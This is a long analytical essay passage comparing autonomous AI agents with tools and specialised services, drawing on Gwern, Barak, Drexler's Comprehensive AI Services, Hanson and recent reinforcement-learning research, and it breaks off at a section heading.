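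If she chooses each load based on the previous result, she starts at 500 kilograms. If that bolt holds, the breaking load must be higher, so she tests the next one at 750. Each test halves the remaining range, which after 10 tests is 1,000/2¹⁰, or just under 1 kilogram. In general, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. Gwern, who takes this result from a 2010 survey by Settles, calls it a toy problem. Real bolts of the same type break at slightly different loads, so the engineer would have to repeat some tests, and the saving would be smaller.

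In harder problems, random data may contain no useful examples. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip an object, because gripping takes a long series of accurate movements. Recorded human behaviour lacks examples of the worst mistakes because experts avoid them, so a system that only imitates experts never learns how to respond to such mistakes. Programs trained only on human games of Go have had trouble with strategies so poor that no competent person would play them. AlphaGo's developers first trained it to predict human moves, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in the human games.

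A critic who works in high-frequency trading accepts much of this but doubts that it has much to do with autonomy. He sees little danger in a program that picks its own training examples or adjusts its own settings, since that is still far from acting freely in the world. Trading programs are among the most autonomous in use, yet their owners tightly restrict what they can do. He expects autonomy to increase gradually, as systems prove capable and safe.

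This objection is largely right. Four of the five levels in the table involve no action outside the computer, and an ordinary chatbot already makes choices at the first level. Active learning doesn't strictly need an agent either. Karnofsky's tool could display "test 750 kilograms next" and leave the test to the engineer, who would lose little time over 10 bolts. Nobody could approve every move in AlphaGo's games against itself, but those games took place inside a computer. A developer can train a system as an agent and sell it as a tool. The finished AlphaGo, for example, could have advised a human player.

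The argument does apply to what companies sell when the most useful training data comes from live use. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor, which makes programming software, gives customers new versions of its coding agent several times a day and uses their reactions as rewards. A chatbot that only suggests code could also be trained on reactions, but it would have no direct record of what happened when the code ran. A company that sells only tools therefore has poorer training data where such feedback matters.

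### An agent that could refrain from acting

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always choose to answer and do nothing else. It can therefore match the tool's performance when actions don't help, and do better when they do. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must operate long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

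The argument is valid, because the best option in a set cannot be worse than the best option in a smaller set inside it. But it concerns the best possible agent, and customers have to choose among the agents that developers can afford to train. Reinforcement learning uses expensive hardware inefficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. For its cost estimates, the research organisation Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15 to 35 per cent for learning from fixed data. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of calculations costs twice as much with reinforcement learning. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to spend it on a more accurate predictor.

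Reliability is a bigger problem, since the proof assumes an agent that refrains from acting when it should. Suppose an agent that pays invoices saves a company £5 on each one, compared with a tool that prepares the payment for a clerk. Once in 10,000 invoices, the agent sends £100,000 to a fraudster whom the clerk would have spotted. Fraud then costs the company an average of £10 per invoice, twice what the agent saves. An agent that stopped to ask at the right moments would beat both the tool and the clerk, but the company may not be able to buy one, even if it is possible to build.

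The agent is worth having only if it makes this mistake less than once in 20,000 payments, and the company can't easily verify that. To be 95 per cent confident, the company would have to watch the agent handle about 60,000 payments in a row without the mistake, and even then fraudsters could change their methods. Checking that a tool has no access to the bank account is much easier. That check is not perfect, as OpenAI's incident of September 2026 showed, but it doesn't depend on predicting the model's judgement.

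Liability is also less clear with an agent. When a clerk approves a bad payment, her employer knows who made the decision. When an agent approves it, the loss could fall on the company, the software seller or the developer of the underlying model, so a cautious buyer has to allow for bearing all of it. For these reasons, a buyer may reasonably pay more for a system that cannot act than for one that is only instructed not to. The superset argument leaves out the cost of insuring the ability to act, which is often the most expensive part of the system to insure.

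### The intelligence forklift

The best-known reply to the learning argument accepts that agents will be built and will be useful. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a large language model to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than the champion strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but with a forklift he could lift more than she can. The strength belongs to the driver and machine together, and the machine has no plans of its own. In the same way, a model that predicts text can supply the intelligence for whoever uses it, whether a person or another AI.

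Barak bases this on where developers spend their computing power. He assumes that a model's intelligence increases with the computation that goes into it, and he estimates that 99.9 per cent of the computation for the chatbots of the time went into predicting fixed text. Training a model to predict text is fast because every fragment gives immediate feedback. Developers could not make 3.6 trillion small corrections to a model if it had to act and wait for a reward before each one. A share-trading agent built on GPT-4 would therefore be a thin layer on top of a very large predictor. Many agents could share the same predictor, so he thought many competing agents were more likely than a single dominant one.

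One commenter replied that training a network to do many difficult tasks would also give it a good understanding of the world. Barak granted that tools alone would not bring the same economic benefits, so he and Gwern disagree more about where an AI's abilities come from than about what companies will sell.

### From fixed text to reinforcement learning

For several years after 2017, events favoured Barak's side of that disagreement. Gwern had written that a tool only gives its best guess from a static set of data and cannot improve itself. Language models learned from such data, and training on more of it gave them a range of abilities that no earlier system had. They also showed few signs of having goals. One sceptic observed that they respond to a prompt and then stop, a gap between intelligence and agency that the theorists had not predicted.

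The economic argument held up better. Programmers connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line, apparently within weeks of gaining access in 2020, and tried to make it work on its own. Developers then used large-scale reinforcement learning, first to improve models' reasoning and later to train them as agents. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of improvement came entirely from further training of that model.

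The figure of 99.9 per cent is now out of date for at least some agents. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the first version, and that this took more computation than the model's original training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says that additional training and reinforcement learning took 85 per cent of the computation. These figures come from the company that sells the models. The 85 per cent also includes prediction on static data, because the company first trained the model further on a large collection of code, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains.

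However, a training stage's share of the computation does not measure how much ability it adds. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages using chess, where a computer can check every move. They first trained language models of up to a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the moves in human games, a stage called pretraining. They then showed the models examples of reasoning about positions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for finding every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

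Across 36 combinations of the two stages, models with little pretraining gained little from reinforcement learning. Models that were better at predicting human moves after pretraining were also better at solving puzzles after reinforcement learning. The best share of computation for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget. The researchers' fitted formula puts it at about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for one with 680 million. They found a similar link between the stages in a mathematical language model with a billion parameters. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages may not carry over, but the results fit neither the view that reinforcement learning adds only a thin layer to a predictor nor the view that the system owes most of its ability to its own actions.

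### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once, and a single try succeeded 23.5 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

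Research on harder problems supports this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reviews research that found that models with only pretraining already check their work and go back to correct mistakes, and that later training mainly teaches them when to do so. In one experiment it describes, starting the model's answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, concluding that no amount of later training can bring out an ability the model did not acquire in pretraining.

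That claim is too strong. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles reinforcement learning mainly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, though it also reinforced wrong moves that were already likely. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports real gains, measured over 128 attempts per problem, when pretraining has not already covered the task thoroughly and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This would explain why studies of standard mathematics problems find little new ability while studies of unfamiliar artificial tasks find more. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, reaches much the same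 conclusion.

The dispute matters less for agents than for tools. A tool that finds the right answer once in 64 attempts can be very useful if a person or a program can pick that answer out. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually cannot try again. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 12 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step that rises to about 82 per cent. Training can therefore turn a useful tool into a workable agent just by making the model more consistent.

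The improvement may also be expensive to use. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* attributes most recent progress to models that write longer chains of reasoning before they answer. In its charts, scores rise steadily only as the amount of text grows exponentially, and the model without reinforcement learning falls just slightly below the trend. If so, customers would pay for the gain every time they used the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to this line of argument, agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already do. But it adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of extra reasoning.

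Developers are blurring the line between the two kinds of training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a method that teaches a model the basic behaviour of an agent, such as dividing up a task and using other software, before any reinforcement learning begins. The model learns by predicting what comes next, first in about 500 billion fragments of text and code and then in recordings of successful work. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) merges the stages. On a set of puzzles, the merged method beat the usual sequence at small and large budgets, though the usual sequence remained competitive at medium budgets on familiar puzzles. A company can therefore give a model much of an agent's behaviour with the same method that produced the chatbots.

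A company that wants to sell an agent doesn't need to train its own base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released for others to use, and added training for programming. Any competitor could start from the same model. This is close to what Barak expected, many agents drawing on a shared predictor, except that the training added on top has become a large part of the cost.

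## The case that specialised services stay competitive

Cursor's agent is specialised, but it depends on a general model that another company built. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that general ability doesn't require a general system. He expected AI to keep growing as a collection of services. An AI service is a bounded function, such as translation, image recognition or software testing, that people or other programs call on. He named the end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection wide enough to cover almost any task.

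The collection of services becomes general because it includes a service that builds new ones. If somebody needs a program that dates pottery from photographs and none exists, a development service builds it. No single service has to be good at everything. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and by that definition the collection has it.

Agents are one kind of product in this scheme. Developers would keep making agents, such as self-driving cars, wherever customers wanted them. But progress in AI would not depend on an agent that improves itself, because the improvement would happen in a research process spread over many programs and people. Drexler reasons that AI can gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. By 2017, programs were already searching for better neural network designs.

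Drexler concludes that a self-improving general agent would offer little that customers couldn't already get. This is nearly true by definition, because he counts coordinating the other services and presenting them through a single interface as services too. A complete collection could look just like a general agent from the outside, but developers would build and test its parts separately, and a customer could replace one of them or buy it from somebody else. The argument is therefore about cost, and whether a system assembled from parts can match one that developers train as a whole. Drexler still thought people would probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many want to.

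### One request, many services

The following example draws mostly on Drexler's accounts of engineering design and biomedical research. Suppose a group of hospital doctors wants to test whether a drug for high blood pressure also slows kidney disease.

1. An interface service talks to the doctors. It asks which patients they have in mind and what result would count as success, and writes an informal description.
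2. A specification service turns the description into technical terms. "Slows the disease" becomes a smaller yearly loss of kidney function, and the budget becomes a maximum number of patients.
3. A design service drafts several trials and calls on narrower services as it works. One finds earlier studies, another checks for clashes with other drugs, and a third calculates how many patients each draft needs. If the yearly loss has a standard deviation of 10 units, and the doctors want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 units at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about 175 patients in each group.
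4. A simulation service runs each draft on imaginary patients and scores the results against the specification.
5. Critic services, preferably from other developers, look for faults, such as a rule that would exclude nearly everyone over 70. A service that predicts what people will object to flags a draft with repeated biopsies.
6. The doctors choose a draft, and an ethics committee and a regulator decide whether the trial may go ahead.

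Suppose that at the third step no existing service can predict how many kidney patients will drop out. A development service gathers records of past trials, trains a predictor on some of them, tests it on the rest and adds it to the collection of services. The design service then calls the predictor as it would any other service.

Drexler suggests matching tasks to services by representing both as long lists of numbers, arranged so that each task lies close to the services that suit it. The orchestrator, the component that splits up the job, then picks a service close to the task. To show how fast this can be, he cites a method the Chinese retailer Alibaba used to recommend products, which finds about 100 close matches among more than 10 million entries in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a development service.

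Finding the closest service quickly is probably the easy part. A predictor trained on American patients may closely match a request about Japanese patients and still give the wrong drop-out rate. The orchestrator needs some way to detect this, which takes more medical knowledge than finding the closest match.

### Learning apart from performing

People mostly get better at a job by doing it, but Drexler points out that software can learn in one place and work in another. Self-driving cars, for example, send their driving records to a central developer, which trains a new version of the software on all the records, tests it and sends it to every car. A fleet of 100,000 cars gathers as much driving experience in one day as a single car would in about 270 years, and each car bears 1/100,000 of the training cost. If the developer corrects each new kind of error as soon as one car makes it, any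 given car has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of being that car.

This partly answers Gwern's argument that agents become more intelligent because they choose what they learn from. The experience may have to come from acting, but one system can act and another can learn from the experience. Cursor trains its coding agent this way.

It is less clear that central learning helps specialists, because its advantage grows with the number of users, N, and so favours the service that has the most. A general agent with 100 million users may receive more legal questions in a week than a small legal service receives in a year. The specialist keeps its advantage only where the general developer cannot get the useful records, as is often the case with hospital records.

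Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the separation itself. He says the worrying systems are those that learn or plan while in use, for instance with an external memory (quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson's response to Drexler's report). Today's agents do this to some extent. A coding agent that keeps notes can apply what it learned from a failed test the next day, even though its parameters haven't changed. Drexler's separation still holds for the parameters, which are the same in every copy. But a developer who tests a new version before release tests it without the notes it will later accumulate.

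### What one training budget buys

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) adds a calculation in favour of specialists. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, N, multiplied by the amount of training text, D. For the best results, developers increase D in proportion to N. So:

cost ∝ N × D, and D ∝ N, which gives cost ∝ N²

A model a tenth of the size therefore costs a hundredth as much to train. The last column below is based on an assumed 20 fragments of text per parameter.

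| What the budget buys | Cost of each model | Total parameters | Total training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model of 500 billion parameters | The whole budget | 500 billion | 10 trillion fragments |
| 100 models of 50 billion | 1/100 | 5 trillion (10 times as many) | 100 trillion |
| 10,000 models of 5 billion | 1/10,000 | 50 trillion (100 times as many) | 1,000 trillion |

Drexler's arithmetic is correct. He adds that the smaller models produce 10 to 100 times as much output per dollar once they are running. But the total number of parameters measures how much knowledge the collection contains only if several other things are true.

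The last column shows the most demanding of them. The rule that makes the cost quadratic also requires 10 or 100 times as much text in total, and each specialist needs its own text. A cardiology model with 50 billion parameters would need a trillion fragments, and there may not be that much good writing on the heart. If the developer has only the original 10 trillion fragments, it could train 10 models of 50 billion parameters, each on a tenth of the text. Together they would have as many parameters as the large model and cost a tenth as much, so when data are scarce, specialisation saves money but doesn't add capacity.

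The calculation also assumes that the specialists' knowledge overlaps little. In practice, they all need grammar, arithmetic and some common sense. If this shared core takes up 40 billion of each specialist's 50 billion parameters, then counting that core once, the hundred specialists have 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040 billion parameters of distinct knowledge. That is about twice the large model's total, rather than 10 times. A model with 5 billion parameters would be too small to hold the core.

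Having to choose a specialist for each job reduces the savings. Suppose cost is proportional to parameter count, and a 500-billion-parameter orchestrator processes a tenth of the text in a job while 50-billion-parameter specialists process the rest. The job then costs 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 units, compared with 10 for the large model alone. That is about 5 times cheaper, rather than the 10 times cheaper it would be with specialists alone, and it doesn't count jobs sent to the wrong specialist.

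Large models can also get part of this saving from a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of a model's parameters on each fragment of text. As Drexler says, this cuts the computation by a constant factor and doesn't change the quadratic growth, but the factor can be large. If the 500-billion-parameter model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time, its training takes a tenth of the computation, which is enough to train only 10 ordinary models of 50 billion parameters. The specialists then have no more parameters in total than the large model, unless they use the same design.

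Shared pre-training changes the calculation more than any of this. Instead of training 100 specialists from scratch, a developer can train one model of 50 billion parameters, copy it, and fine-tune each copy on a different field. If fine-tuning a copy uses 1 per cent as much text as the original training, it takes 1 per cent as much compute. The base model takes 1 per cent of the compute used to train the large model, and fine-tuning all 100 copies takes another 1 per cent. The whole set needs one-fiftieth of the compute in Drexler's calculation, but the specialists share most of their knowledge.

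The owner of the large model can also fine-tune it on the same specialised texts. Fine-tuning 100 copies would cost 10 per cent of what the model cost to train. Cheap fine-tuning therefore helps specialised products, but it gives independent specialists no particular advantage over a company with a general model.

Drexler acknowledges that specialised models have had limited results so far. He explains that doctors and engineers know which data matter and can tell a good answer from a bad one, but rarely know how to train models, while AI companies have concentrated on skills that their own staff can judge, above all programming. It was easier to train one model on everything, since "capital proves cheaper than time, knowledge, and human coordination". He expects AI assistants to remove this obstacle by, for example, guiding cardiologists through building a cardiology model.

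His example of the new arrangement is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model uses 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni is good evidence that a general model does more with specialised tools than without them. It is weaker evidence that a hundred specialised models would beat one large one, because although some of the packages contain trained models, many of the parts are ordinary software or databases.

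### Many tools and many firms

Hanson reached a similar view of specialisation from economics. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), he says that in industry, education and working life, most of the value of people's tools comes from many specific ones and relatively little from the most general. He expects intelligence to be the same, with brains working well because they contain many modules, each useful for some things.

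He thinks people resist this because they picture intelligence as whatever made the mathematician John von Neumann so good. They assume von Neumann was better at about five deep things, when he might have been slightly better at 100,000 small ones. Researchers in the 1960s made a related mistake when they assumed a machine that could play chess could do anything.

In the same interview, Hanson said human-level AI was at least a century away, and that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Language models are a reasonable candidate. One method, predicting text, produced a system that can translate, summarise, write programs and answer medical questions, which in 2019 were mostly separate services. Later development seems closer to his view, since developers have improved these models with a lot of further training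 for particular kinds of work.

One owner can hold many valuable specific tools, as a carpenter does. *How Lumpy AI Services?* treats ownership as what economists call a "make or buy" decision. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a supplier's obligations are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise it does better to buy. A car company may design its own engines, which affect the whole car, and buy its tyres, which it can order by size and test on arrival.

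A specialised service could calculate how many patients a drug trial needs, because anyone can state the question precisely and a second statistician can check the answer. Deciding what counts as success is harder to hand to a separate service, because it affects every later choice in the trial.

Hanson compares the fear of a single all-purpose AI to Marx and Engels's expectation that a monopolist would dominate each industry, and that the monopolists would then merge into a few giants. Most scholars today, he says, don't believe that unregulated firms would grow so large. He accuses Drexler's critics of treating this history as irrelevant to AI. If people worry about large AI firms, he says, governments should remove what favours large technology firms, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them.

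The same research also explains why firms sometimes absorb their suppliers. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) reviews this research, although it argues for specialisation. The costs of dealing with suppliers and writing contracts push firms to integrate, and studies of the chemical industry support this. In software, network effects are a further reason to integrate, because a product becomes more valuable when more people use it or when it connects to related products. Facebook bought Instagram and linked the two, and Microsoft sells its office programs as a connected set.

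AI changes both sides of the make-or-buy comparison. A car company that makes its own tyres pays for rubber and labour for every tyre, whereas a developer that teaches its model a new skill pays for the training once and can copy the result for almost nothing. That makes absorbing a supplier cheaper than it would be in manufacturing. But if AI systems can find a supplier, connect to its software and check what comes back, buying gets cheaper too. Hanson is right that firms don't naturally absorb all their suppliers, but we can't tell from the theory whether the cost of making or the cost of buying will fall faster.

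### Why machines needn't be versatile

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. A recommendation system with trillions of parameters is therefore specialised if it only offers recommendations. They argue that the usual objections to specialisation are mostly about people. A worker who tightens the same bolt all day becomes bored and often ill, and loses any sense of what the work is for. They assume that an algorithm has no welfare to protect, so nobody has to vary its work.

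This removes an objection to specialisation but doesn't supply a reason for it, and several of the reasons people specialise don't apply to machines. A chemist needs years to learn chemistry and can't hand the knowledge to an accountant, so it makes sense to have both. Drexler himself notes that once one machine has learned a skill, another can download it. Adam Smith's pin factory, which split pin-making into 18 operations, gained partly because workers lost less time moving between tasks. A model loses much less time than a person when it switches tasks.

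The paper also appeals to David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that a weaker producer can still be useful to a stronger one by concentrating on the work where its disadvantage is smallest. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal both gain if England makes cloth and Portugal makes wine. But England can't take on Portugal's advantages, whereas a data centre can stop running one model and load another. If a general model does everything better than a specialised one on the same chips, the owner should run the general model. To compete, a specialised model has to be better at its task or cheaper to run. It may well be cheaper because it is small, but that doesn't follow from Ricardo's theory.

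A more technical objection comes from Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. Suppose a researcher measures 10 unrelated quantities once each, with errors of variance 1. If she uses each measurement as her estimate, her expected total squared error is 10. If she instead multiplies each measurement by 1 − 8/S, where S is the sum of the squares of all 10, her expected total error is below 10 whatever the true values are, and only 2 if they are all zero. A similar adjustment works for any three or more quantities. Learning from all the data together can therefore work better than learning each subject separately, even when the subjects are unrelated.

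El-Mhamdi and his co-authors reply that the result ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. Pooled data make it easier to identify individuals, and one malicious contributor can distort the answers for everyone. The paradox also concerns only the total error, which helps specialists more directly because the error on a single quantity can still go up. A hospital that wants good predictions about kidneys does not benefit from a model whose kidney predictions get worse, even if its total error falls.

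The paper's strongest arguments for specialised services concern security. A model that accepts more kinds of request gives attackers more to try, and developers can't easily screen training data that come from all over the web. In a modular system, each part can have only the access it needs. In a hospital, for example, the service that calculates patient numbers never has to see a patient's name, so nobody can steal names through it. This is a good reason for a hospital to prefer specialised services, though it may not apply to buyers with less to lose. The paper concedes that some common tasks, including translation and drafting emails, are extremely hard to specify, which makes it difficult to state what a module for them should do and to check that it does it.

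### Jobs that don't divide neatly

Richard Ngo, another critic whom Hanson quotes, doubted that many complex jobs separate into parts. In the drug trial, for example, each service could do its own part well and the plan could still be poor, because the decisions affect one another. A stricter rule about who can enrol makes the patients more alike, so the trial needs fewer of them, but they are harder to find. That affects the budget, which may force the doctors to settle for a cheaper measure of success.

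Information also gets lost between services. If a doctor mentions that her patients dislike long visits, but the specification has no place for the remark, it never reaches the design service. Ngo thought that requiring every interface to make sense to people would put modular systems at a serious disadvantage.

Drexler answers that an agent has to do the same work. A black box that designs trials must still estimate patient numbers and check for dangerous drug combinations. That is true, but the steps inside a single model can exchange information in whatever form training has produced. In 2025 Drexler predicted that separate models would do this too, by passing each other numerical representations instead of text. This would answer much of Ngo's objection, but it would also make the exchanges harder for people to read, and Drexler presents visible interfaces as one of the safety advantages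 of his design.

Ngo also observed that many services need the same abilities. Nearly every service in the drug trial has to understand medical English and reason about cause and effect, and combining the services takes a broad understanding of the world, so it may be more efficient to merge them. Drexler replies that a service can know a great deal while doing only one thing. For example, a translation service gets better if it knows history and chemistry, but it still only translates.

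I find this a good answer on safety, and a weaker one on cost.

Training a hundred services separately is expensive if each needs broad knowledge. If they share one model to save money, they become a hundred uses of a general model. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler largely accepts this for coordination, which he assigns to large models, and he calls generality itself a specialty.

He also points to a translation system from 2017 as evidence that dividing labour is efficient. It contained thousands of small networks and chose several of them for each piece of a sentence. During training, the networks specialised in different features of language without anyone assigning them. But researchers trained all the networks together, and nobody could have sold one separately. The system is better evidence for specialised parts within a model than for specialised products.

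Peter McCluskey, the third critic in Hanson's post, worried about delay. Drexler wants people, with a lot of help from AI, to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower ones and check that each is acceptable. McCluskey thought this could delay a cure by hours or perhaps months, compared with an agent that pursued the goal directly. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use an agent, but the cancer example came close enough to unsettle him.

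In medicine the incentive is fairly weak. Drexler notes that laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee experiments on patients, so an agent would also have to wait for ethics approval. He also separates basic research on AI methods, which he thinks can run fast with little supervision, from applications, which require finding out what people want. McCluskey's worry applies more strongly in fields where the law doesn't require such oversight.

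### One model for everything

Shah's main objection came from the recent history of AI. Engineers used to build image-recognition systems in stages, with one program to find edges, another to group them into shapes and a third to name the object. In end-to-end training, a single network learns to get from the picture to the name, and training adjusts the whole network after mistakes in the final answer. End-to-end training worked better in vision and then in language, and Shah thought robotics was going the same way. He expected services to arrive first because structured systems need less computing power. Once somebody could build a single general agent, he expected it to outperform them at most tasks.

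Drexler had anticipated this objection about end-to-end training in his report. He accepted that such training was powerful for a single task, but questioned what inputs and rewards could be used to train one system to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. Researchers were then having trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. Drexler also argued that training parts separately gives each one wider experience. A system that learns only from driving may never understand children who chase balls into the road, because it rarely sees them, whereas one that has learned about children in playgrounds will.

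Language models are an answer to Drexler's question that he hadn't considered. The wide experience he wanted from separate components can come from one very large dataset. A language model is trained to predict what comes next in text, and that text covers conversation, traffic law, AI research and children in playgrounds.

The opposing argument is that one large general model will learn to do what each specialised service does. The model has already been trained on much of the same material, and its developer can buy more data on any field that looks profitable. Training on that data may also improve the model's performance in other fields. A specialised service's lead would then last only until the next version of the general model.

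Hanson replies that critics exaggerate how little structure modern systems have. He says that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot, and he expects systems with a much wider scope to need more. Drexler replies that detailed knowledge branches almost endlessly, so a single model would have to be enormous to hold it all, and its cost would rise with the square of its size. AI companies also can't easily collect much of that knowledge, because it is held in hospitals, laboratories and engineering departments.

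These replies are plausible, but Drexler's case has changed since 2019. He wrote then that generality was a challenge for AI, not a default. In 2025 he admitted, "I had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs", and noted that his report predated GPT-2, though he maintained that its broader picture held. His original argument relied partly on general systems being hard to build. He now accepts that companies have built them and argues that using them for everything is wasteful.

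Whether building a specialised model is wasteful depends heavily on how often its task comes up. If a company spends £200,000 on one, including the experts' time, and it saves 2p per document compared with a general model of the same quality, the company recovers its money after 10 million documents. A service that transcribes phone calls or sorts invoices could reach that number quite quickly. A service that designs drug trials never will, so it has to design better trials than the general model does.

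## Overall control as a job for a generalist, human or machine

A service that designs drug trials doesn't decide whether a trial is worth running. That decision belongs to top-level control, which means setting a whole system's goals, dividing its resources, accepting or rejecting results, and stopping it. One can defend specialists by treating this as a separate job:

1. A system of specialists needs something to set its goals, choose specialists, settle conflicts between their outputs, accept results and stop work.
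2. That job takes breadth of knowledge more than depth.
3. Nothing in its description says whether a person or a machine must hold it.
4. Specialists can therefore stay competitive at their own tasks whoever is in charge. If a general agent beats people at the top job, it hasn't thereby beaten the specialists below.

Suppose a company uses AI to develop an electric bicycle. One specialist designs batteries and proposes a heavy one with a range of 80 kilometres. Another designs frames, and its best frame can carry only a lighter battery with a range of 50 kilometres. Each design is good by its own measure, so the conflict can't be settled by either measure alone. Whoever settles it needs to know how far customers ride and how much weight they will accept, but doesn't need to know how to calculate the stress in a weld.

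The second step is the weakest. If two specialists disagree about whether the battery could catch fire, knowing a little about everything won't tell the person in charge who is right. She can order a test or consult a third specialist, but she has to recognise that the disagreement is serious and that the test was fair. Broad knowledge is enough only when someone else can supply the detailed knowledge and she can tell whether they have.

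Stopping an agent also takes more design than it seems to. Agents steer towards their goals by default, so a system made of many agents needs a reliable way to stop each one. The essay *managed vs unmanaged agency* describes an agent that wants caffeine and starts a subordinate process to get coffee. The coffee machine turns out to be broken, so the agent switches to tea. The coffee process now has to give up, instead of pushing for a trip to the coffee shop or disrupting other processes.

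### Generality as a specialty

Drexler calls generality a specialty, meaning that large general models will concentrate on understanding requests, keeping track of context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models do the detailed work. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he compares the large models to a computer's central processor, which directs specialised processors, and to the main contractor on an aircraft, which relies on a chain of specialised suppliers.

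An orchestrator of this kind needs to ask good questions more than to know the answers. Drexler suggests that developers could therefore make it safer by filtering its training data to limit its knowledge of dangerous subjects, then letting it consult outside sources selectively. But he also warns that an orchestrator with minimal abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources. Limiting its knowledge therefore does little unless somebody also limits which specialists it can call.

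Drexler gives machines only part of the top role, since he wants humans to direct the work that AI systems carry out. *Notes on AI for complex, consequential problems* describes how this might work. Several generative models receive a goal as a prompt and propose different plans. Independent critics help to select one, and other agents carry it out under a schedule and a budget. In routine use, the system discards most of the plans. The bicycle company's manager might see five designs, each with criticism from systems that had no part in it, and authorise one up to a fixed cost.

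Under Drexler's division of labour, no single system proposes a plan, judges it and executes it. But this doesn't by itself keep a person in charge, because another model could write the first prompt and authorise the chosen design, and the specialists would work exactly as before. A person stays in charge only if the company decides to keep the manager and can afford to.

### Planner, adviser and actor

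*Decomposing Agency*, an essay by owencb on the Effective Altruism Forum (2024), breaks agency into parts. Someone making tea has a goal (a cup of tea), awareness of the situation (where the kettle is), the ability to plan (go downstairs and put it on) and the means to act (hands and legs). One person usually has all four, but different people or systems can each supply some of them.

| Role of the other party | What the person keeps | What the other party supplies | Example |
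|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The goal, awareness of the situation and the action | A plan | A coach, or a chatbot that suggests what to do |
| Informed adviser | The goal and the action | Awareness of the situation and a plan | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment at home |
| Actor on a set task | The goal and the choice of task | Local awareness, a plan for the task and the action | A web designer who works to a brief |
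| Actor on everything | The goal | All the rest | A doctor who follows the wishes of a patient in a coma |

The first two arrangements are tools in Karnofsky's sense, and the last two are agents. The goal remains the person's in all four, but the patient in a coma has no control over what happens to him. His wishes guide the doctor only because she chooses to follow them, or because the law and the hospital make her.

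A planner may have ulterior motives. As owencb points out, people can plan for goals they don't share. Someone choosing locks for their house, for instance, might work out how a burglar would break in. An AI planner could in principle also plan for goals it doesn't share, but developers might give a powerful general planner goals of its own, accidentally or deliberately.

Planning and acting are also hard to separate over a long job. A web designer who finds that the client's photographs are too small has to change the plan halfway through, and perhaps again later. If the client approved only the original plan, that approval covers little of the finished website.

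The software that executes a model's proposals is separate from the model, so a company can use that software to block payments above £1,000 without understanding how the model arrived at them. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), choices in the surrounding software, such as how it stores memories or when it stops, can make the same model reliable or surprisingly unstable. Whoever controls the software therefore has much control over the agent, even if they play no part in its planning.

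### Two firms

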